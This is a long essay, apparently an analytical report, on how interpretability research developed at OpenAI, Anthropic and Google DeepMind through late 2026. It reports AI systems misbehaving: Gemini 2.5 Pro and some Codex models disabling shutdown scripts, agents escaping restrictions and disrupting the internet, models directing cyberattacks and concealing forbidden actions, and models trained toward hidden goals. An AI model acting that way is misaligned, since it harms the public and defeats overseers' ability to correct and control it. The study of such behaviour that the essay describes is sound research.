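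It is much less clear that OpenAI could have kept the work Altman wanted. Cammarata set it out in October 2026, after many months of studying neurons. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence for superposition. He and Olah had found the circuit in which InceptionV1 seemed to spread its car feature over several dog neurons. He now says that no later part of the network uses that combination, so the network was not storing a car there.

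In his account, most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things started with one thing and spread to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to two unrelated things.

The project he started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, and *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) describes him as a long-standing pessimist about understanding networks in detail. But he now estimates that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an openly available Chinese model, have one main function (he counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately). He used public models, so he didn't need OpenAI's weights.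 If he had stayed at OpenAI, he might have made the same discovery there, or he might have spent those months on a project his employer considered more promising.

Other researchers dispute how much he has found. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of the best models.

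*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) bears on whether the approach will work at scale. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active on a word to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, explaining one step of a large model therefore requires accounting for far more of them. OpenAI was thus considering a very high price for a company whose best-known recent claim was still in dispute.

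The price is some evidence against the first reading. OpenAI could have tried to hire Cammarata alone, but the talks were about buying a whole company, with a platform, customers and staff that were mostly new to OpenAI. The purchase would also have given OpenAI control of a business that its main competitor had helped finance.

#### Demand rising once models misbehave

The second reading is that OpenAI wanted interpretability more because its models had begun to cause trouble. The timing supports this well. The talks took place while staff were trying to explain the breaches, and they seem to have started before Cammarata's essay made Goodfire famous. Goodfire's assignment in November also fits the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that tests of a finished model could not have caught one of the year's best-known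 incidents, involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, because the incident arose much earlier in development. A team that watches a model's internals during training might notice such a problem in time.

The report on Cammarata's essay cites MIT Technology Review's account of a summer in which groups of AI agents from several leading companies escaped their restrictions and disrupted parts of the public internet, which left the whole industry eager for better oversight. If demand for oversight rose across the industry, OpenAI's particular history of departures explains less of its own interest.

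But the incidents created demand for every kind of oversight, not only interpretability. The remedies in OpenAI's July statement were new tests, further alignment training, closer monitoring, and more visibility and control for users. The November agreements also stemmed partly from a public pledge to admit independent evaluators, which Altman made in September after Anthropic made a similar one. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under an accord with the White House. Some of the apparent demand for Goodfire's methods may have been demand for reputable outside assessors.

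Both readings are probably partly right. The incidents better explain why OpenAI approached Goodfire in 2026 and not in 2024, when it had just lost much of its team and made no comparable public effort to replace it. The departures help explain why it had to look outside the company. If OpenAI had a large internal team in the spring of 2026, before the breaches, that would count heavily against the departures reading. Author lists can't settle whether it did, because companies also employ interpretability researchers who publish nothing.

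Goodfire's refusal mattered more to researchers elsewhere than OpenAI's motive did. If Goodfire had accepted, OpenAI would have absorbed one of the main employers of interpretability researchers outside the frontier laboratories, and could have decided which models Goodfire's staff studied and what they published. Goodfire remains a separate company, though Anthropic is one of its investors and OpenAI is one of the organisations it works for.

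## Case history: Anthropic

Anthropic's interpretability team has had a steadier history than OpenAI's. Chris Olah and Dario Amodei made interpretability central to Anthropic when they left OpenAI to start the company. Until about the end of 2025, the team pursued a single long-term programme of breaking a language model into parts that people can understand, then working out how those parts produce the model's behaviour. The team changed methods several times, usually because the current one had run into an obstacle.

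### Attention heads and superposition, 2021–2022

In the framework paper of December 2021, Elhage and colleagues asked whether anyone could reverse engineer a transformer, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. They thought success could help explain current safety problems, and perhaps let researchers anticipate the problems of powerful models not yet built (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*).

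The team soon understood some of the attention heads. For example, a model can use two heads in successive layers to continue a repeated sequence. At each word, the first head records the previous word. The second looks for an earlier place where the recorded word matches the current word, and copies the word at that place. If a text has mentioned "Marie Curie" and reaches "Marie" again, the two heads predict "Curie".

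The neurons were much harder to interpret. Olah wrote in the July 2025 *Circuits Updates* that the team had no way to extract features at the time of the framework paper. The researchers could follow information from word to word, but they often could not tell what it was.

In June 2022, Anthropic's researchers changed the model's activation function, the rule that determines how strongly a neuron fires, and more of its neurons then seemed to match recognisable concepts. That September, *Toy Models of Superposition* examined why a network would pack unrelated concepts into one neuron. The researchers built networks small enough for them to follow the whole process, according to the summary on the *Transformer Circuits Thread*.

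Two neurons can represent three features instead of two, with rare errors, if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart and the features are seldom active together. If one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, and a reading along either of the others gives −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. A network that sets negative values to zero then recovers all three features perfectly. If two features are active together at strength 1, the reading for each is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half its true strength. But if each feature is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, a given pair is active together on only one input in 10,000.

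Amodei traces the idea to older mathematics on compressed signals, and says this work gave the team a strong theoretical reason to pursue superposition as the explanation. However, the researchers had chosen the features in the toy networks themselves, and would have to discover the features in a real model.

### Sparse autoencoders, 2023–2024

The team first looked for features in small networks that recognise handwritten digits, which it expected to be easier than language models. In the January 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Adam Jermyn and colleagues reported that it was harder than they had thought. Their method found features, mostly templates for particular ways of drawing a digit, but they couldn't tell whether the network used these templates or the method had only grouped similar images. If the network had a definite number of features, the reconstruction error might fall steeply until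 the method had learned that many, then level off. They looked for this bend in the error curve but did not find one.

They also trained language models to activate very few neurons at a time, hoping that each active neuron would have one meaning. OpenAI's sparse models of 2025 restrict the weights instead. In an extreme version of Anthropic's approach, one neuron fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" of "diplomacy", and the model used the signal's strength to tell them apart. A similar counterexample had already led the team to give the approach low priority and try to untangle ordinary models.

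In October 2023 the team published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which reported that a sparse autoencoder had found a large number of readable features in a one-layer language model. By January the team had applied the method to an eight-layer model and then to models with billions of parameters, where one feature responded to the idea of uniqueness in many languages. But the doubt from the digit experiments remained, because Jermyn and colleagues kept finding interpretable features without clear evidence that these were the "true features" or that they had found them all.

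In May 2024 the team reported that the method also worked on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and that some of the features it extracted seemed relevant to safety. By then the research depended heavily on Anthropic's computing power as well as on access to Claude. More than half the features in a very large autoencoder could easily be "dead", meaning that they never activated and the computing power spent on them was wasted. Jack Lindsey and four colleagues studied how best to divide a computing budget between the size of an autoencoder and the length of its training. The team was also recruiting, and wrote on the *Transformer Circuits Thread* in 2024 that it expected to grow substantially into 2025.

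Even a long list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. The team had started working on this problem by January 2024, using networks that predicted activations at one point in the model from those at an earlier point. These networks imitated a step of the model's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder only describes its state.

### Circuit tracing, 2025

The result was circuit tracing, a method for following the steps a model takes on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Both papers appeared in March 2025.

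Their introductory example was the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might work out that the state is Texas and then find its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. Both would produce the same answer, so the researchers had to look inside the model to tell which it was doing.

#### Building a readable substitute

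They first trained a readable substitute for the model's neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. The neurons of a transformer sit in layers that process the information at each word separately. Each transcoder feature reads the activations at one layer, k, and helps to predict the output of the neurons at that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer m is:

ŷ(m) = D(1→m) · f(1) + D(2→m) · f(2) + … + D(m→m) · f(m)

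Here f(k) is the list of active features at layer k, and D(k→m) holds the learned weights from those features to layer m. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises both prediction error and feature activity. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the neurons in an 18-layer test model with transcoder features, the most likely next word stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. The test left out words that the original model could predict very easily. For the Dallas prompt, the researchers therefore added correction terms for everything the features missed and copied the attention patterns from the original model. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original, but only on that prompt, and it may still compute that output differently.

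#### Drawing and testing the graph

They then drew a graph of the features that were active on the prompt. The connection from feature s to feature t is the activation of s multiplied by the weight between them:

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

A feature becomes active if the total input from its connections passes a threshold. Suppose "Texas" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to the feature for saying "Austin". The feature for saying a capital has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, and a correction term contributes −1. The total is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, with "Texas" contributing more than the feature for saying a capital. The researchers cannot interpret the correction term, but they can use its size to measure how much of the explanation is missing.

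Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A program removes the features that contribute least, which typically cuts the number of features by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. The graph can still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers group related features by hand. The simplified graph shows the two-step route from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", along with a shortcut directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

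The graph describes the substitute model, so its account of Haiku is only a hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by suppressing groups of features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" features weakened, the features for saying a capital barely changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

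The last test is the most convincing, because a model that relied entirely on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to answer "Sacramento". Some of the other agreement with the graph is weaker evidence, because the procedure holds activations in the early part of the network at values the researchers set, so certain effects are bound to match. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's answers the best check.

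#### What it found, and how often it worked

Two of the other cases are closer to safety work. Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum and separately looking up the last digit, but when the researchers asked how it got 95, its answer described the school method of carrying the one. The team also studied a model that colleagues had trained to pursue a hidden goal, pleasing a flawed automatic grader. A feature for the grader's flaws was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject. When they suppressed this and related features, the chance that the model would make one particular unwanted addition to a poem fell from about 48% to 12%.

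These examples were the successes, as the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. Even then, it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. It also could not explain why attention heads attended to particular tokens, a problem the team began to address in July 2025. Anthropic acknowledged that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words, while current models write thousands of words of reasoning.

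In May 2025 Anthropic released software for drawing the graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits participants in its Fellows program, who worked with an outside group, Decode Research. The software runs on popular open models, so other researchers could continue the work on those models if Anthropic stopped, but they couldn't repeat the experiments on Haiku.

### Amodei's case for interpretability

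Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025, a month after the circuit-tracing papers. He argued that many of the dangers of AI come from not understanding how it works. Developers cannot rule out that a model has learned to deceive them, and they have no systematic way to block every trick that makes it reveal dangerous knowledge. He also thought that, if the dangers were real, interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that would persuade sceptics.

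Amodei worried that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, before interpretability was ready. He considered it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems worked. Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He expected a fuller version, a kind of brain scan for very advanced models, to take longer, but said he would bet strongly on having it within five to ten years.

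Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability and investing in startups in the field, and he invited readers to apply for jobs on the team. He gave no budget, staff numbers or share of computing power, so outsiders had even less to check than with OpenAI's promise to give the Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power. He also gave a commercial reason for the research. Anthropic would try to sell interpretability in industries where customers will pay for an explanation of a model's decisions, and he told competitors who didn't want this to happen to invest more themselves.

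Part of his optimism came from an exercise in which one group at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw and other groups tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since the groups knew there was a flaw to find and other methods also contributed.

Amodei added a warning to the plan, comparing interpretability to exam questions that a teacher keeps out of the lessons. If developers train a model until its internals look good, it may learn to produce reassuring internals, and interpretability would lose its value as a check. Repeatedly using the results to decide how to adjust training would also weaken the check, though more slowly.

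### Emotion concepts and the Jacobian lens, 2026

In its main interpretability papers of 2026, Anthropic's team paid less attention to complete circuits and more to larger patterns in a model's activity. In April the team showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotion concepts such as fear, and that these influence the model's outputs. Findings like this don't require researchers to break the whole model into parts.

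The paper described these as "functional emotions", a term the psychologist James Gross objects to in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Gross, 2026). He argues that emotions in animals and people have two functions, to interpret a situation and then to reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions in response. He accepts that the findings partly support the first function, although Claude's representations are more uniform than the brain activity behind human emotions. He finds the evidence for the second mixed, because the representations change Claude's output without that wider reorganisation. His criticism is about whether Claude has emotions, but for safety work it matters more that the representations affect behaviour, which Gross does not dispute.

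Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders in May. One copy of the model writes a description of a list of activations, and another copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activations accurately but doesn't directly reward truthful or readable descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. The tool helped them find that Claude Opus 4.6 had treated a situation as a test without saying so.

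The Jacobian lens followed in July. It lists, as words, the concepts a model is representing partway through its computation. The team used it in a paper arguing that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on and reason with, and much more automatic processing underneath.

A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change in each earlier number in a network would change each later one. If raising one activation by 0.1 raises a later one by 0.3 at one word in a text and by 0.1 at another, the entries for these two words are 3 and 1, and their average is 2. The lens averages such tables over many words to get one fixed table per layer, then applies that table to the activations a researcher wants to read.

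However, a single noisy entry can easily spoil an average. If a third word gives an entry of −20, the average drops from 2 to about −5.3, which has the wrong sign. In October 2026 Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented an improved version that sorts activations into clusters, computes a table for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each table, which in practice mostly means discarding the clusters that give poor results. In their tests it found the intermediate ideas in a model's reasoning more reliably. They released the code and a demonstration on an open model, Qwen3.6-27B.

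Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also used the lens to reconsider the reasons researchers had given for abandoning single neurons. They looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in an open Llama model adds the name "John" for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

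The result weakens one reason for building sparse autoencoders. It does not refute superposition, since a neuron that contributes one concept at a time can still contribute different concepts on different occasions. It fits Cammarata's argument that neurons are more readable than he and Olah once thought. The work came from Anthropic's Fellows program, ten days before the company's interpretability team announced its change of priorities.

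### The priorities update of December 2026

Lindsey published the update on 3 December 2026. The team had mainly focused on a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully. Over the previous year, its priorities had "shifted substantially" towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier.

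One reason was growing concern that models' written reasoning will become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The addition example from 2025 had already shown that a model's account of its own method can be wrong. The team now wants to improve and deploy monitoring that reads activations directly.

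Another reason was real misbehaviour by Claude and other AI systems, which had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions that their instructions forbade. Investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted and what in the situation led it to act, and interpretability researchers are well placed to help. Lindsey writes that the team has recently put significant effort into these investigations, including one into a cybersecurity test involving the UK's AI Security Institute. He also cites an assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents, which appears on Anthropic's *Alignment* page as well, where a separate team's work is presented. Interpretability researchers are evidently working more on problems they share with colleagues elsewhere in the company.

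Lindsey's remaining reason concerns generalisation, meaning how training on one set of tasks changes a model's behaviour on others. In OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, for example, training a model on wrong answers in one narrow subject led to bad behaviour in many. If researchers could see which internal traits a training method strengthens, they might predict such an effect before the model goes into use. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also described the hope of anticipating problems, but by working out the model's detailed computations.

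Anthropic still does basic research. Lindsey lists the science of model cognition and generalisation among the current directions, along with monitoring and searching for the causes of unwanted behaviour. He also describes new work that studies models "at different levels of abstraction", which fits the papers on emotion concepts and the Jacobian lens.

The reduction affects the complete, part-by-part decomposition of models, which used to be the team's main focus. The team's publications suggest that this work had already shrunk before the announcement. In 2025 the team published two long papers on circuit tracing, then a series of technical pieces on transcoders and attention. Between April and July 2026 it covered sparse autoencoders and the connections between features in short updates, while its long papers were about emotion concepts, translating activations into prose, and the Jacobian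 lens. Publications are an imperfect guide because a company may keep some research private. The two autumn projects, on the lens and on neurons, came from the Fellows program. If trainees now do more of the basic work, it could be easier to end than work done by permanent staff.

### How far a founder's backing protected the programme

Amodei's support protected the research for several years. More than a year passed between *Toy Models of Superposition* and the first success with sparse autoencoders on a language model, and the team kept growing afterwards. By contrast, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team after ten months. Olah's position as a co-founder probably helped too, since he could argue for long-term work from inside the company's leadership. The team could also attract people from rivals. The byline of the May 2026 paper includes Dan Mossing and a Jeff Wu, who is very probably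 the researcher who co-led OpenAI's neuron project in 2023.

But the backing did not settle what the team researched. If the priorities changed over the year before December 2026, the change began about eight months after Amodei wrote that Anthropic was doubling down. Lindsey presents it as the team's own response to events, and there is no public sign that Amodei or Olah ordered or opposed it. Google DeepMind's change of direction suggests that part of the pressure came from the state of the science, which a founder's support cannot change.

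Amodei had also promised something more practical than full reverse engineering, which was to detect most problems in a model by 2027. A monitor that reads activations could help with that even if nobody understood the whole network. Work that becomes useful 6 to 18 months after the update would do so between June 2027 and June 2028, so some of it could still meet his date. On this reading, Anthropic kept Amodei's goal and gave up part of the method that had seemed best for reaching it. The new priorities are harder to reconcile with his warning about exam questions, because the team's findings become less useful as an independent check on a model the more often Anthropic uses them to adjust its training.

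A large, well-funded group has reduced its work on fully explaining commercial models, and researchers elsewhere can replace only part of what was lost. In a November discussion of Goodfire's claims about readable neurons, testingthewaters regretted that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the techniques apply to the laboratories' own models, whose designs are secret.

The update was two days old on 5 December 2026, too recent for considered replies from other researchers. The most direct argument against its direction is in Cammarata's October essay, although he was not writing about Anthropic's plans. If he is right about how readable neurons are, Anthropic has reduced its work on complete explanations just as they were becoming easier to obtain.

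## Case history: Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team gave up the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks a year before Anthropic's team reduced its own work toward that goal. The DeepMind researchers urged others in industry and academia to follow them. They also explained their decision publicly and at length, so outsiders can examine it much more closely than anything that happened at OpenAI.

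### How the team began

Tom McGrath founded the team, according to Goodfire, the start-up he later co-founded. He was at DeepMind from 2019 to late 2023, as MATS's *Thomas McGrath* records, so he must have started it in those years. (MATS is a training programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors.)

Google had already done interpretability research, but mainly at Google Brain, a separate laboratory until Google merged it with DeepMind in 2023. Olah did his early research there, and *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* credits him with a part in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and *Activation Atlases*. He had moved to OpenAI before McGrath arrived at DeepMind. McGrath's research subjects at DeepMind included AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, so the new team looks more like a fresh start than a continuation of Olah's work. The clearest personal link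 to Olah came later through Neel Nanda, who had co-written the 2021 framework paper at Anthropic.

Nanda told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that he joined the DeepMind team expecting to be an individual researcher. The team's lead unexpectedly stepped down a few months later, and Nanda, who had no management experience, ended up in charge "by accident". His account contradicts a wiki entry on the PrivacyTools site, which credits him with starting the team in February 2023. By July 2025 he had also mentored about 50 junior researchers, seven of whom were working at frontier AI companies, so his views on research reached well beyond his own team.

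### Circuits in large models

Early research on circuits in language models used small ones, and nobody knew whether the same methods would work on models of commercial size. In 2023 Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind tried them on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, as it answered multiple-choice questions. They found a small set of attention heads and neuron layers that push the model towards the letter of the right answer. Some of these heads seemed to identify an item by its position in the list, such as third. But when the researchers replaced the usual answer labels with random letters, this explanation covered only part of what the heads did.

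Two other projects on McGrath's list found obstacles to this kind of research. One, on copy suppression, described an attention head that lowers a word's score when other parts of the model are about to copy that word from earlier in the text. A researcher who looks only for parts that promote the model's answer will miss such a head.

The other paper described the Hydra effect, now more often called self-repair. When researchers switch off one layer of a model, a later layer can change its output and make up for part of the loss. Suppose a layer adds 4 points to the score of the correct word. Switching it off should lower the score by 4, but if a later layer then adds 3 points more than usual, the score falls by only 1. The researcher may conclude that the first layer hardly matters. Switching parts off is a standard way to test a circuit, so self-repair makes much of the field's evidence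 harder to interpret.

### Sparse autoencoders and the decision of March 2025

Nanda recalled in a conference talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), that the team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It published Gemma Scope, a free set of them for Google's Gemma 2 models, and designed versions that reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active features. Zero error would have been an excellent result, but nobody knew what a smaller but nonzero error meant, or how small it had to be. Nanda doubts he learned much in the first half of 2024.

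The team then began to ask what researchers could do with an autoencoder that they couldn't do more simply without one. In the same period, Nanda became more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability, a view he has held since mid-2024, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that the team would give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The eight signatories included Nanda, Lieberum, Arthur Conmy and Rohin Shah, who heads Google DeepMind's work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The team reasoned that if sparse autoencoders will one day help to catch a deceptive model, they should already be useful for something new. It tested them on a practical task, detecting harmful requests, and they did worse than simple probes.

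Smith and colleagues called this result disheartening but said that it alone wouldn't have changed their plans. They gave more weight to similarly disappointing results from other groups that had used autoencoders for different kinds of probing, for removing knowledge from models and for steering. The few clear successes came mostly from rather contrived settings. They argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, good examples should not be so hard to find.

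The DeepMind researchers speculated that the field had invested too much in autoencoders, but they did not tell others to stop working on them. They still thought autoencoders were useful for exploring a puzzling behaviour when the researcher does not yet know what to look for, and said they might return to them if someone made progress on the main flaws. They advised anyone who continued with the method to study why it fails instead of improving the reconstruction figures. They planned to work on comparing models, on models deliberately trained to deceive, and on models that reason in writing.

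### The pivot of December 2025

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the start of December 2025, the team extended this judgement from one method to the whole ambitious programme. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had been disappointed by the programme's progress, including their own. Larger autoencoders captured more concepts but still left substantial errors. Self-repair still spoiled causal experiments. Models designed to be readable showed no sign of becoming efficient enough to use at the frontier. The behaviour that mattered most now involved long written reasoning, random sampling of words and outside tools, whereas most circuit methods explain the choice of a single word.

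The team's other, more hopeful reason was that models had started to show behaviour that safety researchers had previously only imagined, such as recognising a test or cheating to obtain a reward. Researchers could also train such behaviour into a model on purpose, which gave them a case where they knew the right answer. The team's favourite example was the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a direction taken from a single pair of prompts worked as well as or better than autoencoders, despite the effort the field had put into them.

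#### A goal, a measurable task and the simplest method

Under the team's method, a researcher first chooses a "North Star", a long-term goal that would help make AGI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. Because nobody can check success on future models yet, the researcher then picks a proxy task, a measurable problem on a present model that should track progress towards the goal. Following what the team calls "method minimalism", the researcher starts with prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probes and steering, and builds something more complicated only if these fail.

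The team lets researchers explore freely in a promising setting for a fixed period, ideally two weeks. They then have to turn what they discovered into a prediction that someone outside interpretability could check. For example, "Steering with this direction will make the model blackmail people more often" would count, but "This feature seems to represent testing" would not.

The team's study of shutdown resistance illustrates its preference for simple methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems on a computer when it learned that the computer would shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when it had been told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning and suspected that conflicting orders to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown had confused it. When they added a sentence saying that the shutdown took priority,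 the model complied every time, so they did not need to examine its activations.

Nanda told Wiblin that anyone could have done this work on an open model. But Palisade, a research nonprofit, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the extra sentence. The Google DeepMind team had no access to those models, so it could only guess why.

#### Finding a hidden goal

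Some proxy tasks do concern a model's internals. If the North Star is to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems, a suitable proxy task is an exercise like Anthropic's, in which one group trains a secret goal into a present-day model, other researchers try to identify it, and the organisers check their answers.

A correct answer doesn't show which tool helped find it, so the organisers need to compare groups with and without sparse autoencoders. If three of four groups with autoencoders find the goal and only one of four without them does, the autoencoders probably helped, although eight groups are too few to be sure. If three of four succeed in both cases, the goal was easy to find.

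The task can also be a poor substitute for the real problem. In the exercise at Anthropic, the researchers received documents that included some obviously suspicious training material, and Nanda and colleagues point out that some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. The developer of a model that was really scheming might have no such documents. Next time, the organisers could withhold them. They could also let only a weaker model, and not the researchers, read the model's answers, to imitate a future in which people can't follow what an AI writes. The team's rule for any proxy task is to ask whether success would make the researcher more confident about the long-term goal, and to replace the task if it wouldn't.

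### The debate over pragmatic interpretability

Replies appeared within days. Much of the disagreement was over whether researchers can tell in advance which work will matter. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a comment on the team's statement that they can't do this for the most important breakthroughs. His examples were Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them.

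Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, made a similar case with the history of Venetian glass. The glassmakers of Murano had turned their craft to making spectacles, and Galileo ground their glass into lenses for a telescope. The Venetian senators doubled his salary because the telescope could show them distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, for no practical purpose, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau, whose laboratory studies how language models represent facts and meaning, thinks AI offers a similar opportunity to learn what thinking is. A reader objected that Galileo was working on the great questions of his day rather than being idly curious. Bau agreed and revised the text, which brought his account closer to the team's idea of curiosity in a well-chosen setting.

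The team conceded that undirected research might produce the largest discoveries and that some of the field should do it, though its members disagreed about how much. But it argued that curiosity-driven work is already over-supplied, because it is what many researchers enjoy most. It also argued that long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps that researchers can test along the way.

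Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic did not fit the two-week limit well. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lindsey found measurable tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. The steering experiment began with someone wondering what would happen. Nanda and colleagues replied that Lindsey's team could work under looser rules because it had excellent judgement and was among the first to see inside each new Claude model, where much was left to discover. Few readers had either advantage, so Nanda and colleagues were in effect recommending stricter discipline to outsiders partly because outsiders lacked the companies' access.

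#### Whether partial methods will last

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's sparse-circuits work, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking for himself, not OpenAI. He mainly argues that future AI will probably be very different from current models, and that someone who knows why a safety method works can foresee when it will stop working. He compares relying on a method only because it has worked so far to fixing broken software by changing settings at random until the fault goes away.

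Gao also denied that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with the values its written explanation predicts, then check whether the model performs well. They can also test a circuit by removing the rest of the model, as OpenAI did with the circuit for quotation marks. His sparse models had produced circuits far simpler than the best-known one from 2022, which used more than two dozen attention heads. But he admitted that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use less strict tests.

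A commenter on Gao's post questioned what full understanding would mean. They argued that no one can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, or answer even one question about it with certainty, because some structure elsewhere in the network might overturn the answer. They also asked why the aim should be called ambitious if it is only a fairly reliable answer. But they liked most of the ambitious projects and thought many of them more likely to remain useful for very different systems, so the practical disagreement was smaller than the titles of the two posts suggest.

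Another reader thought pragmatic methods were more exposed to the danger Amodei described in his comparison with exam questions, because acting on a probe's warnings puts pressure on a model to hide its faults. A deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge a version of this danger, saying that a lie detector could pass every benchmark by catching only models that admit to lying. They recommend that researchers keep looking for flaws in their own tests, which helps when a task is badly chosen but doesn't remove the pressure on the model.

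#### Whether measurement crowds out understanding

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a later critique, argues that research on a model's internals takes more resources than prompting but has to beat it on the same metrics, so the work that survives is whatever improves the score, whether or not it improves understanding. The team had already replied to a milder form of this objection, saying that a proxy task can test understanding, such as by requiring researchers to predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving its user. Projects built around such tasks would avoid much of the criticism, though a team in a hurry may find a detection score easier to produce.

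*What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* argues that pragmatic work merely strengthens existing plans, while ambitious work might one day guarantee that an AI is reporting its beliefs honestly. Google DeepMind's team had largely accepted that description in a companion post to the December statement. It aimed to help other areas of safety where they were weak, and to determine whether a particular harmful act came from scheming or confusion, which it considered much more feasible than proving that a model would never scheme. Shah replied to Ngo that most progress in the world comes from partial improvements, and that a collection of them could greatly reduce the risk. Ngo thought that this relied too much on luck.

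That dispute is about how hard AI safety is, and interpretability results can't settle it. The team's advice to the field is easier to assess because it was explicitly about what the next researcher should do, given what everyone else was doing. If ambitious reverse-engineering was overcrowded, moving people away from it made sense, but Nanda and colleagues admitted that they found it "pretty hard to tell" whether it was. Their case has also weakened since December 2025, because Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction. Another researcher doing ambitious work would now have fewer colleagues and probably more left to find.

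### What the team has produced, and who has left

The new approach was already visible in 2025, in projects that the team carried out or supervised through MATS. One, called thought anchors, finds the sentences that matter in a model's written reasoning. The researchers have the model continue many times from just before a sentence and many times from just after it, and compare how often it reaches the right answer:

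importance = P(right answer | reasoning up to and including the sentence) − P(right answer | reasoning before it)

If 40 of 100 continuations that start just before the sentence are right, and 70 of 100 that start just after it are right, the sentence has an importance of 0.3. The method doesn't use activations, so outsiders can apply it to any model if they can make it continue a partly written chain of reasoning.

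Another project compared a reasoning model with the ordinary model it came from. The ordinary model could already backtrack from a mistake if the researchers made it write "Wait", but it was bad at judging when to do so. The researchers then had the ordinary model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

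The team also searched the records of Gemini 3 Pro's training for odd behaviour, and found some awareness of being tested as well as statements such as "My trust in reality is fading". Outsiders could not have done this work because the records are private.

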